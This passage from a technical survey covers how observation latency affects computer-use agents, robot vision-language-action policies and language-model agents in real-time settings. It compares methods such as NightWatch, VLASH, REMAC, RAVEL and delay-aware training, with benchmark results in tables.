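Detectors have since become faster. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) points out that the task becomes much simpler once a detector can finish within one frame interval. Under Li and colleagues' rule, its boxes are then always exactly one frame old, so it only has to forecast one frame ahead. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the test to detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from a car's cameras. It also adds random latency, which testers can set to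 match their own hardware.

These tests all use recorded video, in which the car drives the same way whatever the detector finds. They measure how well the boxes match the present scene, but not whether a car that relied on them would brake in time.

### Agents that work from screenshots

Computer-use agents are language models that also process images and operate a computer by clicking and typing. Their observations are much older than those of robots. Most of these agents take a screenshot, reason about it, act, wait for a fixed time, and then take another screenshot. They don't see anything that happens between screenshots.

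Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay from screenshot to action on ten tasks from OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks that agents carry out on a virtual desktop. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Other papers now cite this average as typical, but it comes from only ten tasks and one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, define two errors that result from this way of working:

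- A stale action is one that was valid on the screenshot the agent used but is no longer valid on the screen when it is carried out. For example, a dialog box may have covered the button.
- A premature observation is a screenshot taken before the screen has finished responding to the last action, for example while a page is still loading.

A longer sleep prevents some premature observations but wastes time. In Su and colleagues' tests on OSWorld, the screen took a median of 1.2 seconds to settle after an action, but after 1% of actions it took more than 15.8 seconds. A two-second sleep is therefore too long after most actions and still too short after some.

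### NightWatch

Su and colleagues' remedy is NightWatch, a program that monitors the screen while the agent works. It uses a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, which receives ten frames per second. When the picture changes, the model answers some of 16 fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the button the agent wants to click is still there. It gives each answer a probability, and simple rules turn the probabilities into three kinds of intervention:

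1. **Interrupt.** If a dialog, an error message or a different page appears while the agent is reasoning, NightWatch cancels the reasoning and gives the agent a new screenshot.
2. **Void.** If the target of an action has moved, changed or disappeared by the time the agent is ready to act, NightWatch discards the action.
3. **Wake.** After an action, NightWatch takes the next screenshot as soon as the screen has settled, which replaces the fixed sleep.

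NightWatch does not change the agent. In one test, the agent had to click a cyan square in a game where several squares kept changing places. It took 5.8 seconds to produce the click, and by then an orange square was in that position. NightWatch discarded the click, and the agent's next one was correct.

Knowing when to wake is hard because a page can stop changing while it waits for data. Su and colleagues trained the small model on recordings, which let them look ahead and label a still screen as settled only if nothing important changed in the following second.

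The tests of NightWatch used two agents, one running the large model MiMo-V2.6-Flash and the other the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. They covered 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified and 49 from DynaCU-Bench, whose web pages change on their own. Each agent tried every task three times.

| | MiMo, fixed sleep | MiMo, NightWatch | Qwen, fixed sleep | Qwen, NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified: success | 66.3% | 68.0% | 56.3% | 58.7% |
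| Time per task outside reasoning | 197 s | 133 s | 190 s | 112 s |
| Total time per task | 666 s | 615 s | 702 s | 625 s |
| Steps with a premature observation | 9.6% | 2.6% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| Steps with a stale action | 17.4% | 8.3% | 17.2% | 11.8% |
| DynaCU-Bench: success | 39.5% | 44.2% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

The time saved is the best-supported result. NightWatch cut the time agents spent on everything except reasoning by 33 per cent with the larger model and 41 per cent with the smaller one. Total time fell by only 8 and 11 per cent respectively, because the agents spend most of their time reasoning.

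The evidence for higher success is weaker. The differences on OSWorld-Verified are within the variation between runs. On DynaCU-Bench, the larger model gained 4.7 points and the smaller one gained none. Su and colleagues also ran the larger model with the same two-second sleep inside NightWatch's own control program, where it succeeded on 33.3 per cent of tasks. That is 6.2 points below its score in the benchmark's program, so details of the set-up can change the score by more than the 4.7-point gain.

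The figures for stale actions also overstate the danger, because they include every step in which any significant part of the screen changed before the action. On OSWorld-Verified, the area around the target itself changed in only 1.2 per cent of the larger model's targeted actions with a fixed sleep, and 0.8 per cent with NightWatch. Such changes were much more common on DynaCU-Bench, at 15.9 per cent of targeted actions when Su and colleagues switched off voiding and 3.6 per cent with the full system.

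NightWatch can't make the agent reason faster. On 21 of the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks, the larger model failed in every run, with or without NightWatch. The agent spent about 9 seconds reasoning per step on these tasks, and the message or game position it needed had often disappeared before it finished. Cancelling its reasoning only makes it start again on a screen that will also be out of date when it finishes.

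### Checking first and acting later

Operating systems have long had the same problem with files. A program checks that a user may change a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, another program can make the name refer to a different file, so the first program opens a file it didn't check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

One standard remedy is to open the file first, then check and change it through the open file, which stays the same file even if the name now points elsewhere. The other is to combine the check and the use in a single atomic operation, which nothing can interrupt.

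An agent can't check something on a web page and click on it in a single, atomic step. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Atomicity for Agents* that scripts, timers and server messages keep changing the page, and that the browser treats an agent as another source of clicks. No standard command freezes the page while the agent decides. People don't need one, and freezing pages would interfere with how modern sites work.

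Jiang and colleagues built nine pages and tested ten open-source agents on them and on five real websites. The pages changed in one of three ways while the agent was reasoning: the layout moved, a value such as a price changed, or something such as a login code expired. All ten agents failed every test with changed values or expired codes. In one case, agents told to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600 bought it after the price had risen from $500 to $700.

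Three of the ten agents coped with layout changes. They choose an element of the page, such as a particular button, so the click still goes to that button after it moves. The others click at a position on the screen. Choosing an element doesn't help when the button stays the same but the price beside it changes.

### Checking again just before acting

Agents can't check a page and act on it in one step, so Jiang and colleagues shorten the time between the two. Their program records every relevant change to the page's content and layout while the agent reasons. Just before the agent acts, the program checks this record and, if the page has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user.

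They added this check to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the check, the agent went wrong in every case, and a written warning about page changes made no difference. With the check, it never carried out a wrong action. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. The gap between checking and acting was about 0.13 seconds, while the agent's reasoning took about 10 seconds.

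That perfect score counts only the wrong actions that the check prevented, so a program that cancelled every action would score just as well. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can trigger alerts. The check also can't help when a login code expires before the agent finishes reasoning.

Checks that compare screenshots can also miss changes that don't show. Xu built one that compares the area around the target, the whole screen and the list of open windows before each action. In tests that deliberately changed the screen, when the change was visible, the check stopped all 180 actions it should have stopped, with no false alarms. It stopped almost none when the page looked the same but the button now did something different.

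False alarms matter more on pages that change constantly. When Su and colleagues tried Xu's method on DynaCU-Bench, the larger model's success rate fell from 39.5 to 33.3 per cent, with most of the drop on live dashboards and brief notifications. They attribute this to pixel comparison, which can't distinguish a routine update from one that makes the click wrong. NightWatch's questions are meant to make that distinction.

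Agents that never use a screen have the same problem. An agent may find a free slot in a calendar with one software tool and book it with another, and somebody else may take the slot in between. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, collected 66 tasks of this kind in a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench, and judged that 56 of them could go wrong if the data changed between steps. They tried three defences:

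- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of risky plans only from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools found 25 per cent of the risky sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14 per cent of those that the agent planned. It used only the descriptions of the tools, and not the user's request.
- Combining two tools into one, so that the agent doesn't stop to reason between them, cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the tests with the messaging program Slack.

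With all three defences, the share of completed runs containing a risky sequence fell from 12 to 8 per cent. The combined tools are the most useful of the three, but they work only for pairs the monitor has identified, and it misses most of those pairs.

A combined tool still leaves a short gap between the two steps, because the calendar handles them separately. Closing the gap completely requires support from the system that holds the data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a condition, such as "click this button only if the price is still $500". The browser would check the condition and click in one atomic step, or cancel the click and return a message that the agent should look again. They also suggest a command that briefly freezes the part of the page around the target. Either would prevent the purchase at $700, but the agent would still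 need to identify which details of the page its decision depended on.

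## Robot policies that compute while the robot moves

Robot arms that follow written instructions have the same problem as computer-use agents, on a shorter timescale. Many run a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images, an instruction such as "put the cube in the tray" and the robot's state (the positions of its joints and gripper), and outputs movements. A typical VLA has a large network, called the backbone, that processes the images and text, and a smaller one, called the action expert, that produces the movements. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (Zhu, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) puts one run of π0, a widely used open VLA with 3.3 billion parameters, at about 100 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Some other open models take more than 300 milliseconds.

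A robot that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per action. VLAs therefore predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, each time they run. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses chunks of 30 actions, which cover one second. The robot executes all or part of a chunk before it switches to the next.

Many action experts build a chunk by denoising, which starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps, often ten, into a movement. Two runs on the same image can therefore produce different chunks, such as one that reaches round the left side of a cup and another that reaches round the right.

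### Assuming no delay without a simulator

Many VLAs learn from demonstrations that people record by steering the robot. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training. For each moment t in a recording, the model receives the image and the robot's state at t and learns to output the actions recorded from t onwards. The demonstrations are recorded in real time and include the person's reaction time, but this pairing leaves no time for the model to compute. The model therefore learns actions that suit the moment the image was taken.

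The usual tests don't expose this. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAVEL* that two popular benchmarks, LIBERO (simulated tasks for one arm) and RoboTwin 2.0 (for two), pause the simulation until the model returns its actions. A model that takes a second to compute each chunk of actions can therefore score as well as one that takes 10 milliseconds. Cai and colleagues' average success rate of 98.7 per cent on LIBERO, for example, doesn't account for the time their model takes to compute.

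Chen (2026), in *Same Path, Less Time*, kept LIBERO's clock running during inference. The VLA π0.5 succeeded in 96.3 per cent of attempts with no delay and in 95.8 per cent when the robot stopped to compute. The success rate hardly changed because the objects in LIBERO stay still while the robot computes. But successes per 1,000 control steps fell from 6.07 to 4.65, a drop of 23 per cent.

When objects move, older images also lower the success rate. RAVEL reports that success on a benchmark of moving objects fell from 47 to 31 per cent when the age of the images increased from two control steps to eight.

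### Counting the lost steps

Chen's robot takes one action every 50 milliseconds, and one run of π0.5 takes about 150 milliseconds, or three steps. If the robot executes eight actions and then waits three steps for the next run to finish, it stands still 27 per cent of the time.

Some remedies make inference slower. One that Chen tested takes 1.79 times as long, or about 269 milliseconds. That is 5.4 steps, and because a new action can start only at the next step, the cost is six. The robot may keep moving during those six steps, but it moves on an older plan, and the first six actions of the new chunk are out of date when they arrive. (Some papers round down, and would count five.)

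The delay also depends on where the model runs. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimated delays for π0 at 50 actions per second of one step on a desktop graphics card, two on a computer inside the robot, and 13 on a slow cloud server over 4G. Earlier studies mostly considered delays of no more than four steps.

### Waiting or switching

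In the simplest method, the robot takes an image, holds still while the model computes, executes the chunk of actions, and starts again. The model gets a fresh observation, as in training, and the method works well as long as nothing else moves.

This approach reacts slowly. If something changes just after the robot takes an image, the robot finishes computing, executes a whole chunk based on the old image, and computes again before it can respond. Tang and colleagues put this worst-case delay at 559 milliseconds for a 500-millisecond chunk and an inference time of 29 milliseconds. A robot that computes continuously while it moves needs at most two inference times, or 59 milliseconds, to respond. The pauses also cause other problems. In *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that pausing often led a real Franka arm to drop objects.

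Asynchronous inference means computing the next actions while earlier ones are still running. The idea is older than VLAs; Xiao, Ibarz and colleagues studied it as "concurrent control" in *Thinking While Moving* (2020). According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers in that period mostly trained policies from scratch and did not deal with action chunks.

The naive version for chunks works as follows, for a delay of three steps:

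1. At step 0, send the newest observation to the model and keep executing the old chunk.
2. At step 3, the new chunk arrives. Skip its first three actions, which were meant for steps 0 to 2.
3. Continue from its fourth action.

Success depends on skipping the right number of actions at the start of each new chunk. When Chen changed his method so that every chunk started from its first action, the arm repeated movements it had already made, and success fell from 93.5 to 71 per cent.

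Even with correct skipping, naive switching can fail because the model chose the new actions for a scene that is three steps old, and because the two chunks may disagree. If the old chunk goes left round the cup and the new one goes right, switching halfway can send the arm into the cup. Wang and colleagues tested naive switching on Kinetix, a set of simulated two-dimensional physics tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. It succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts with no delay and 45 per cent with a delay of four steps.

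### Making the new chunk continue the old one

Real-time chunking, which Black, Galliker and Levine introduced in 2025, addresses the disagreement between chunks. It uses inpainting, a method from image generation in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. Here the known part is the set of actions that the robot will execute while the model computes. At every denoising step, the program compares the start of the unfinished chunk with those actions and adjusts the whole chunk to bring the two closer together, so that the rest of the chunk continues the movement already under way.

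This method needs no retraining, but calculating each push requires running the action expert both forwards and backwards, which roughly triples the computation needed for denoising. How much this matters depends on the model. For π0.5 on an H100 graphics card, Tang and colleagues measured an increase from 23 to 48 milliseconds. For SmolVLA, a smaller VLA that does most of its arithmetic in the backbone, Agouzoul measured an increase from 405 to 470 milliseconds on an older card. The extra time means the robot acts on an older observation, and inpainting adds no newer information about the scene.

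A later version by Black, Ren and colleagues does this work during training. For each example, the training program draws a random delay of d steps, as latency randomisation does in a simulator. It gives the model the first d recorded actions and scores only its predictions of the rest. On the robot, the actions that are about to run replace the recorded ones. The model's input is then an old observation plus these pending actions, which amounts to the augmented state. Inference takes no longer than before.

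This version can fail because successive actions are similar, so the model can lower its training error by just continuing the actions it was given. Cai and colleagues saw this on a real two-armed robot folding towels. When the robot picked up several layers of a towel by mistake, it kept repeating the same flinging motion and never let go to try again.

In the modified action expert, only the actions immediately after the given ones can draw on them. Later actions have to rely on the images and the instruction. With this change, the robot folded 1.2 towels a minute, compared with about 1 using either the unmodified method or stop and wait. In a Lego disassembly task, the modified version also sorted bricks faster than the others, though both asynchronous versions had slightly lower success rates than stop and wait.

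### Rolling the robot's state forward

VLASH, Tang and colleagues' method, starts from the fact that the robot's own future is largely known. If the gripper is 20 centimetres from a cup and three pending actions will each move it 1 centimetre closer, it will be 17 centimetres away when the new chunk begins. For a robot whose actions are small displacements, the predicted state is the current state plus the sum of the pending actions:

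ŝ(t+d) = s(t) + a(t) + … + a(t+d−1).

The model receives this predicted state together with the latest image, and outputs a chunk that starts at the moment of the switch. The image and the state now describe different times, which misleads a policy trained only on matching readings. VLASH therefore trains the model on mismatched readings, pairing each image with the robot's state a random number of steps later and with the actions recorded from then on. Because one image now goes with several correct action sequences, the model has to use the state to choose between them. Tang and colleagues found that VLAs otherwise make little use of the state.

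They tested π0.5 on a real robot that played table tennis and whack-a-mole against the clock:

| Method | Serves returned, out of 20 | Moles hit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | 0 | 3.2 |
| Naive switching | 0 | 8.6 |
| Real-time chunking | 0 | 11.0 |
| VLASH | 11 | 28.8 |

VLASH predicts only the robot's future state, so the positions of the ball and the moles still come from the old image. It makes the prediction by adding actions to the robot's current state, which works only if actions and states can be meaningfully added. They can't be in LIBERO, because the actions are velocities and the state is a position.

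### Masked chunks

REMAC, the method of Wang and colleagues, also ignores the actions that will arrive too late. In training, it draws a random delay d and masks the first d actions of the chunk when scoring the model. Recorded actions are always good, but on a robot the model has to continue from its own imperfect ones, so REMAC starts training with recorded actions and gradually replaces them with the original model's predictions. It trains only a small add-on, at most 1.5 per cent of the model's size. At run time, it keeps the actions that overlap with the old chunk.

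On Kinetix with a delay of four steps, masking alone raised success from 45 to 64 per cent, and the full method raised it to 78. Wang and colleagues also ran 30 trials per method on each of three grasping tasks with the real Franka arm, scoring how many stages of the task the robot completed. On the hardest task, REMAC scored 0.81, real-time chunking 0.75, stop and wait 0.67 and naive switching 0.46. With another 150 milliseconds of delay, real-time chunking did much worse and REMAC stayed ahead.

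REMAC's gain may not carry over to every VLA. *JEPA-Tuner* (Qu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of REMAC on LIBERO. With SmolVLA and a delay of five steps, REMAC succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts, compared with 78 per cent for naive switching. With π0.5, it was the best of the existing methods at delays of 10 and 15 steps.

### The May 2026 comparison

Each of these methods first appeared with its own code, models and tests. In May 2026, Agouzoul put four of them into shared code and compared them with naive switching, entirely in simulation. The four were the two versions of real-time chunking, VLASH, and A2C2, which Sendai and colleagues proposed in 2025; REMAC was not included. A2C2 leaves the VLA unchanged and adds a small correction network. At every control step, this network uses the newest observation to adjust the next action in the old chunk. Each correction took about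 7 milliseconds in Agouzoul's measurements.

The first tests used ten Kinetix tasks, with 2,048 attempts per task for every setting. With chunks of 16 actions, the delay ranged from 0 to 8 steps. A2C2 did best at almost every delay. At eight steps it still succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts, compared with fewer than 40 per cent for naive switching. With chunks of 30 actions and delays up to 15 steps, A2C2 again did best, followed by VLASH and then real-time chunking with simulated delays. Inpainting was barely better than naive switching at long delays.

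The second set used SmolVLA on 40 LIBERO tasks, with chunks of 50 actions, ten attempts per task, and delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 15 and 20 steps. The approximate success rates at the two ends were:

| Method | No delay | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Naive switching | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking by inpainting | 75% | 20% |
| Trained on delays up to 4 | 57% | 33% |
| Trained on delays up to 8 | 60% | 25% |
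| VLASH, trained up to 4 | 57–61% | 49% |
| VLASH, trained up to 8 | 57–61% | 55% |
| VLASH, trained up to 16 | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

Inpainting did best up to a delay of two steps, and A2C2 did best from four steps onwards. Inpainting's lead at zero delay is odd, since there is nothing to correct. Agouzoul lists 10 executed actions per chunk for inpainting and 50 for the tests in general, so the lead may come from more frequent observations of the scene.

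The VLASH figures are too favourable because Agouzoul gave VLASH the robot's true future state, which no real robot has. He did this because summing LIBERO's actions doesn't give the robot's state, and he treats the results as an upper limit.

Engineers rarely know the exact delay in advance, so he also tested delays longer than any in training. On Kinetix, he trained the version of real-time chunking with simulated delays on delays up to 4, 8 or 15 steps. The resulting models performed about as well as one another at every delay tested, including delays they had not seen in training. VLASH was more sensitive to the training range. Training it on delays up to 15 steps helped at delays of six or more but lowered performance by nearly 10 percentage points at short ones. On LIBERO the pattern reversed. The real-time chunking models trained on simulated delays lost much of their success by a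 delay of 20 steps, while VLASH trained on delays up to 8 steps hardly changed, though it was given the true future states.

Agouzoul suggests that longer chunks partly explain the reversal. He kept every delay constant within a test and did not retune the methods, so the ranking could change on a robot with jitter. Qu and colleagues later got a ranking that differed from his in one respect. With π0.5 and a delay of five steps, VLASH succeeded in 52.5 per cent of attempts and naive switching in 94.5. This may be because π0.5 receives the robot's state as text, which Tang and colleagues say makes the numbers harder to learn from. They recommend adding a direct numerical input.

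### Fine-tuning under inference latency

Demonstrations improve a VLA only up to a point, and developers increasingly improve it further with reinforcement learning on the robot itself. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues built on a method that leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small second policy to choose the random numbers from which denoising starts. Different starting numbers lead to different movements, so the small policy can steer the VLA.

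With asynchronous inference, the standard method makes this choice from the observation at the start of inference, and the result takes effect many steps later. Learning then suffers for the same reason as in the theory of delayed decisions: the outcome also depends on pending actions that the small policy doesn't receive. Zhu and colleagues' version, ARLI, adds two inputs:

1. The actions that the robot will execute during inference.
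2. A second observation, taken after inference has begun. The action expert needs its starting numbers only once the backbone has finished, and in π0 the backbone takes about two-thirds of the time.

ARLI ran on a real robot cell with two UR5e arms, using π0.5 at 60 actions per second. The full delay was 10 steps, or 167 milliseconds, and the second observation was 7 steps old when the new actions began. The robot had to plug a power connector into a box, put a shoe in a narrow bag, and set a bag upright with both arms. With ARLI, success started at about 40 per cent and came close to 100 on all three tasks within 100 to 125 attempts. The standard method, whether it stopped to compute or used real-time chunking, struggled to reach 80 per cent on the connector and the bag in the same number of attempts. These rates are rough because they are averages over the last ten attempts during training.

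Giving the policy only the pending actions worked about as well as the full method on two of the tasks, but did not reach a high success rate at setting the bag upright. In simulation, using both inputs clearly worked better than using either one alone.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the delay can reduce performance. Let ω be the most that the best policy could lose by choosing its next chunk d steps early. With chunks of k actions and discount factor γ, Q-learning from delayed observations performs at most ω/(1 − γᵏ⁻ᵈ) worse than the best undelayed policy that uses chunks. For γ = 0.99, k = 50 and d = 10, that is about 3ω. If the delay takes up nearly the whole chunk, say 10 steps of 12, the bound grows to about 50ω and guarantees little.

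### Results from autumn 2026

RAVEL, from September 2026, shortens the wait for each action. It keeps a queue of future actions at different stages of denoising, with the next one almost finished and the last one still random. At every control step, the action expert refines the whole queue once, releases the first action and adds a new random one at the end. The backbone runs separately. The action expert uses the backbone's latest output and the number of steps since the image that output is based on. A small extra network also supplies features of the newest image.

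Chen and colleagues ran 20 trials per method on a real xArm7 arm, which returned table-tennis balls and grasped cubes from a moving conveyor belt:

| Method | Balls returned | Cubes grasped | Median observation age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | 0% | 0% | 309 ms |
| Naive switching | 5% | 20% | 236 ms |
| Real-time chunking | 0% | 0% | 465 ms |
| VLASH | 25% | 90% | 244 ms |
| RAVEL | 75% | 95% | 118 ms |

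This is the strongest real-robot evidence here that fresher observations help with fast objects, although RAVEL's developers ran the competing methods themselves. On the simulated benchmark of moving objects, RAVEL succeeded in 47 per cent of attempts, compared with 26 per cent for stop and wait. RAVEL relied heavily on the elapsed time in its input. When the researchers reset this time to zero each time the backbone finished, as if the image were new, the success rate fell from 45 to 17 per cent.

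JEPA-Tuner, from November, predicts changes in the scene as well as in the robot. During training, a small network learns to predict the features the VLA will extract from a later image, given the current features and the actions in between. On the robot, the action expert uses this prediction in place of the old features. Qu and colleagues compared it with eight other methods on LIBERO, and it came first in five of six settings. With π0.5 and a delay of 15 steps, it succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts, compared with 32 per cent for naive switching.

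They also tested the method on two kinds of real arm. In one test, an arm in Minnesota used a model on a server in New York, with a delay of 0.8 to 0.9 seconds. With the method, the arm put a cube in the right compartment of a tray in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 13 for naive switching and 11 for a model trained on simulated delays. The differences are small for 20 trials, and the cube wasn't moving.

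Chen's own method, also from November, is meant to make up for the delay by moving the robot faster. It denoises in a single step, which cuts the delay for π0.5 from three control steps to two, and follows the planned path at up to 1.5 times the demonstrated speed, except while the gripper opens or closes. In simulation on LIBERO, it achieved 7.96 successes per 1,000 steps, compared with 5.99 for naive switching and 6.07 for the robot with no delay. Its success rate was 95 per cent, the same as for naive switching. But when the target moved at 6 centimetres per second, it achieved 1.20 successes per 1,000 steps and naive switching 1.15, a difference well within the noise.

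## Language-model agents in environments that do not wait

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model writes its reasoning and then a command for a tool, such as a web browser or a code editor. A program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop repeats. Developers improve these agents with reinforcement learning, by scoring whole attempts at a task. Schneider and colleagues point out that during this training, the environment usually does not change until the model has finished reasoning and sent its command.

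The training score usually depends only on the outcome. If a thousand extra tokens of reasoning raise the success rate from 60 to 62 per cent, training reinforces them, whether they take ten seconds or ten minutes. Developers can subtract a small penalty for every token, but a fixed penalty doesn't account for when the delay occurs. An agent guiding a frog across a road would receive the same penalty for thinking while the frog is on the kerb as for thinking while it is in the middle of the road, where delay is more dangerous.

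Tests are often built on this assumption too. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) lists nine well-known benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena, for agents that operate websites, phones or desktops. In all nine, observations and actions strictly alternate.

### Training against a token clock

In November 2026, Schneider and colleagues measured how much this kind of training hurts performance when the environment does not wait for the model. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on three versions each of Frogger and Snake, then tested it on a fourth version of each. The Frogger test required crossing the road and returning to the starting cell, and the Snake test required eating five numbered items in order. The game advanced once every 400, 200, 100 or 50 tokens (50 tokens is about two sentences), whether or not the model had chosen a move.

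When the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50, an agent trained in a waiting version of the games lost at least 97 per cent of its reward on every task. A second agent trained with a fixed budget, which cut off its reasoning before each update. It lost 43 per cent on the training tasks and 54 per cent on the held-out ones. Schneider and colleagues' own method lost 18 and 31 per cent. It makes three changes to ordinary training:

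1. **Real-time trajectories.** The agent practises in a game that keeps moving, so attempts with too much reasoning score badly.
2. **Observations during reasoning.** Each new game state enters the model's input as soon as it exists, even halfway through a line of reasoning. Without this change, the agent receives nothing new until it has acted, and may plan around cars that have already passed.
3. **Rising time pressure.** Training starts at 1,600 tokens per update and shortens the interval in stages. For a target of 50 tokens, it cuts the interval by about a fifth after every 40 of the 640 training steps.

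They added these changes one at a time in Snake. The table gives the reward earned, out of 1, at three intervals:

| Tasks and interval | Waiting world | + real-time trajectories | + observations during reasoning | + rising time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, 200 tokens | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Training tasks, 100 tokens | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Training tasks, 50 tokens | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
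| Held-out task, 200 tokens | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Held-out task, 100 tokens | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Held-out task, 50 tokens | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Practice in a moving game accounts for most of the improvement. Fresh observations help mainly at 200 tokens, presumably because shorter intervals leave little reasoning to revise. Rising pressure helps most at 100 tokens. On the held-out task at 50 tokens, fresh observations and rising pressure together add only 0.08. Each column builds on the one before it, so the table can't show how well rising pressure would work alone.

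The reasons for failure are even more informative. In Frogger's held-out task, Schneider and colleagues separated games in which a car hit the frog while the agent was still reasoning from games that ended with a wrong move:

| Agent | Won at 400 tokens | Won at 50 tokens | Hit while reasoning, at 50 | Wrong move, at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in a waiting world | 49.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
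| Trained with a fixed budget | 97.2% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| Full method | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

The agent trained in an environment that paused while it reasoned never lost because of a wrong move. It had learned to play Frogger well, but it had also learned to reason for longer than the traffic allowed. The agent with a fixed budget always acted in time, but with 50 tokens it usually chose badly. With the full method, the model itself learned when to stop reasoning. Muppidi and colleagues used a separate network for that decision in their game planner.

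### Separating latency from ability

An agent can miss a deadline because it is slow or because it doesn't know what to do. Running the same task with and without counting the agent's thinking time separates the two causes. In *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which models work together to defuse a bomb, the bomb's timer can either keep running while a model writes or pause until the model finishes.

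The best-known results of this kind come from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which tested assistants on 1,120 scenarios in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chat and a calendar. In 160 of these scenarios, grouped under the name Time, the agent must act at the right moment. In one, it asks the user's colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The Time scenarios last at most five minutes.

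*ARE* (2025), Meta's report on the software behind Gaia2, describes two ways of accounting for thinking time. By default, the simulator pauses while the model generates text, measures how long that took, and moves the simulated clock forward by the same amount. In "instant" mode, every action takes one simulated second, however long the model reasoned.

On the Time scenarios, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting succeeded in 0.0 per cent of attempts with the default clock and 34.4 per cent in instant mode. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate rose from 8.1 to 26.7 per cent. The models, tasks, tools and grading were the same in both modes, and the models could reason for just as long, so the difference comes from latency. The failures that remain in instant mode, about two-thirds of GPT-5's attempts, have other causes. Froger and colleagues note that some scenarios need several actions at almost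 the same moment, but their agent could take only one action at a time.

More reasoning improved GPT-5's performance on ordinary tasks but worsened it on timed ones. As its reasoning setting went from minimal to low to high, its success rate on multi-step tasks without special timing rose from 31.9 to 52.7 to 69.2 per cent. On the Time scenarios, it fell from 5.2 to 2.3 to 0.0 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet did not show this trade-off, scoring 8.5 per cent with extended thinking and 8.1 without. This may be because its thinking version wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps.

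The default clock still overstates how well the agents perform, because it leaves out time lost to server errors. When Meta's researchers ran the tests in real time, scores were lower, largely because model providers limited how often the agent could send requests.

These are 2025 models. The newest run of the Time scenarios, in *SCLATE* (2026), was meant to test a simulator clock, not to rank models. *SCLATE* ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 25 Time scenarios and 25 that require adapting to other people's replies. Pass rates with a clock that only ran steadily overlapped with those for a clock that could also jump ahead. Two sets of 25 scenarios are too few to detect a small effect, but the result fits the distinction between speed and waiting, since skipping time in which the agent has nothing to do needn't mislead it.

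### A shooting game for newer models

Newer models have the same difficulty when the world moves quickly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, built a shooting game in which agents collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. The game either waits for each model or advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds. They switched off extended reasoning in every model. These are the scores, out of 1, for the level with a single agent:

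| Player | Median response time | Game waits | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,235 ms | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,459 ms | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,861 ms | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 301 ms | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 208 ms | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 95 ms | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67 ms | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
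| Simple rule-based program | under 1 ms | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini was by far the best player when the game waited for each move. When the game advanced every 250 milliseconds, Gemini did worse than two much weaker models running on a local graphics card, and a simple program with hand-written rules beat every model. Across all levels, the share of Gemini's shots that hit a target fell from 82 per cent when the game waited to 23 per cent at 40-millisecond steps, because targets had often moved by the time it fired.

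The models in the table differ in more than speed, so Wang and colleagues also added delay to a single model, Qwen 3.5 27B. With 250-millisecond steps, its average score over four levels was 0.33 with no added delay, 0.29 with 250 milliseconds, 0.18 with one second and 0.12 with three. This is good evidence that latency itself causes the losses.

For the same reason, giving an agent memory and more time to reason can lower its score. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini a memory and let it reason in several rounds before each action, which raised its median response time from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. In a level where four agents cooperate, these changes improved its score when the game waited, made little difference at 250 milliseconds, and lowered its score at 40 milliseconds.

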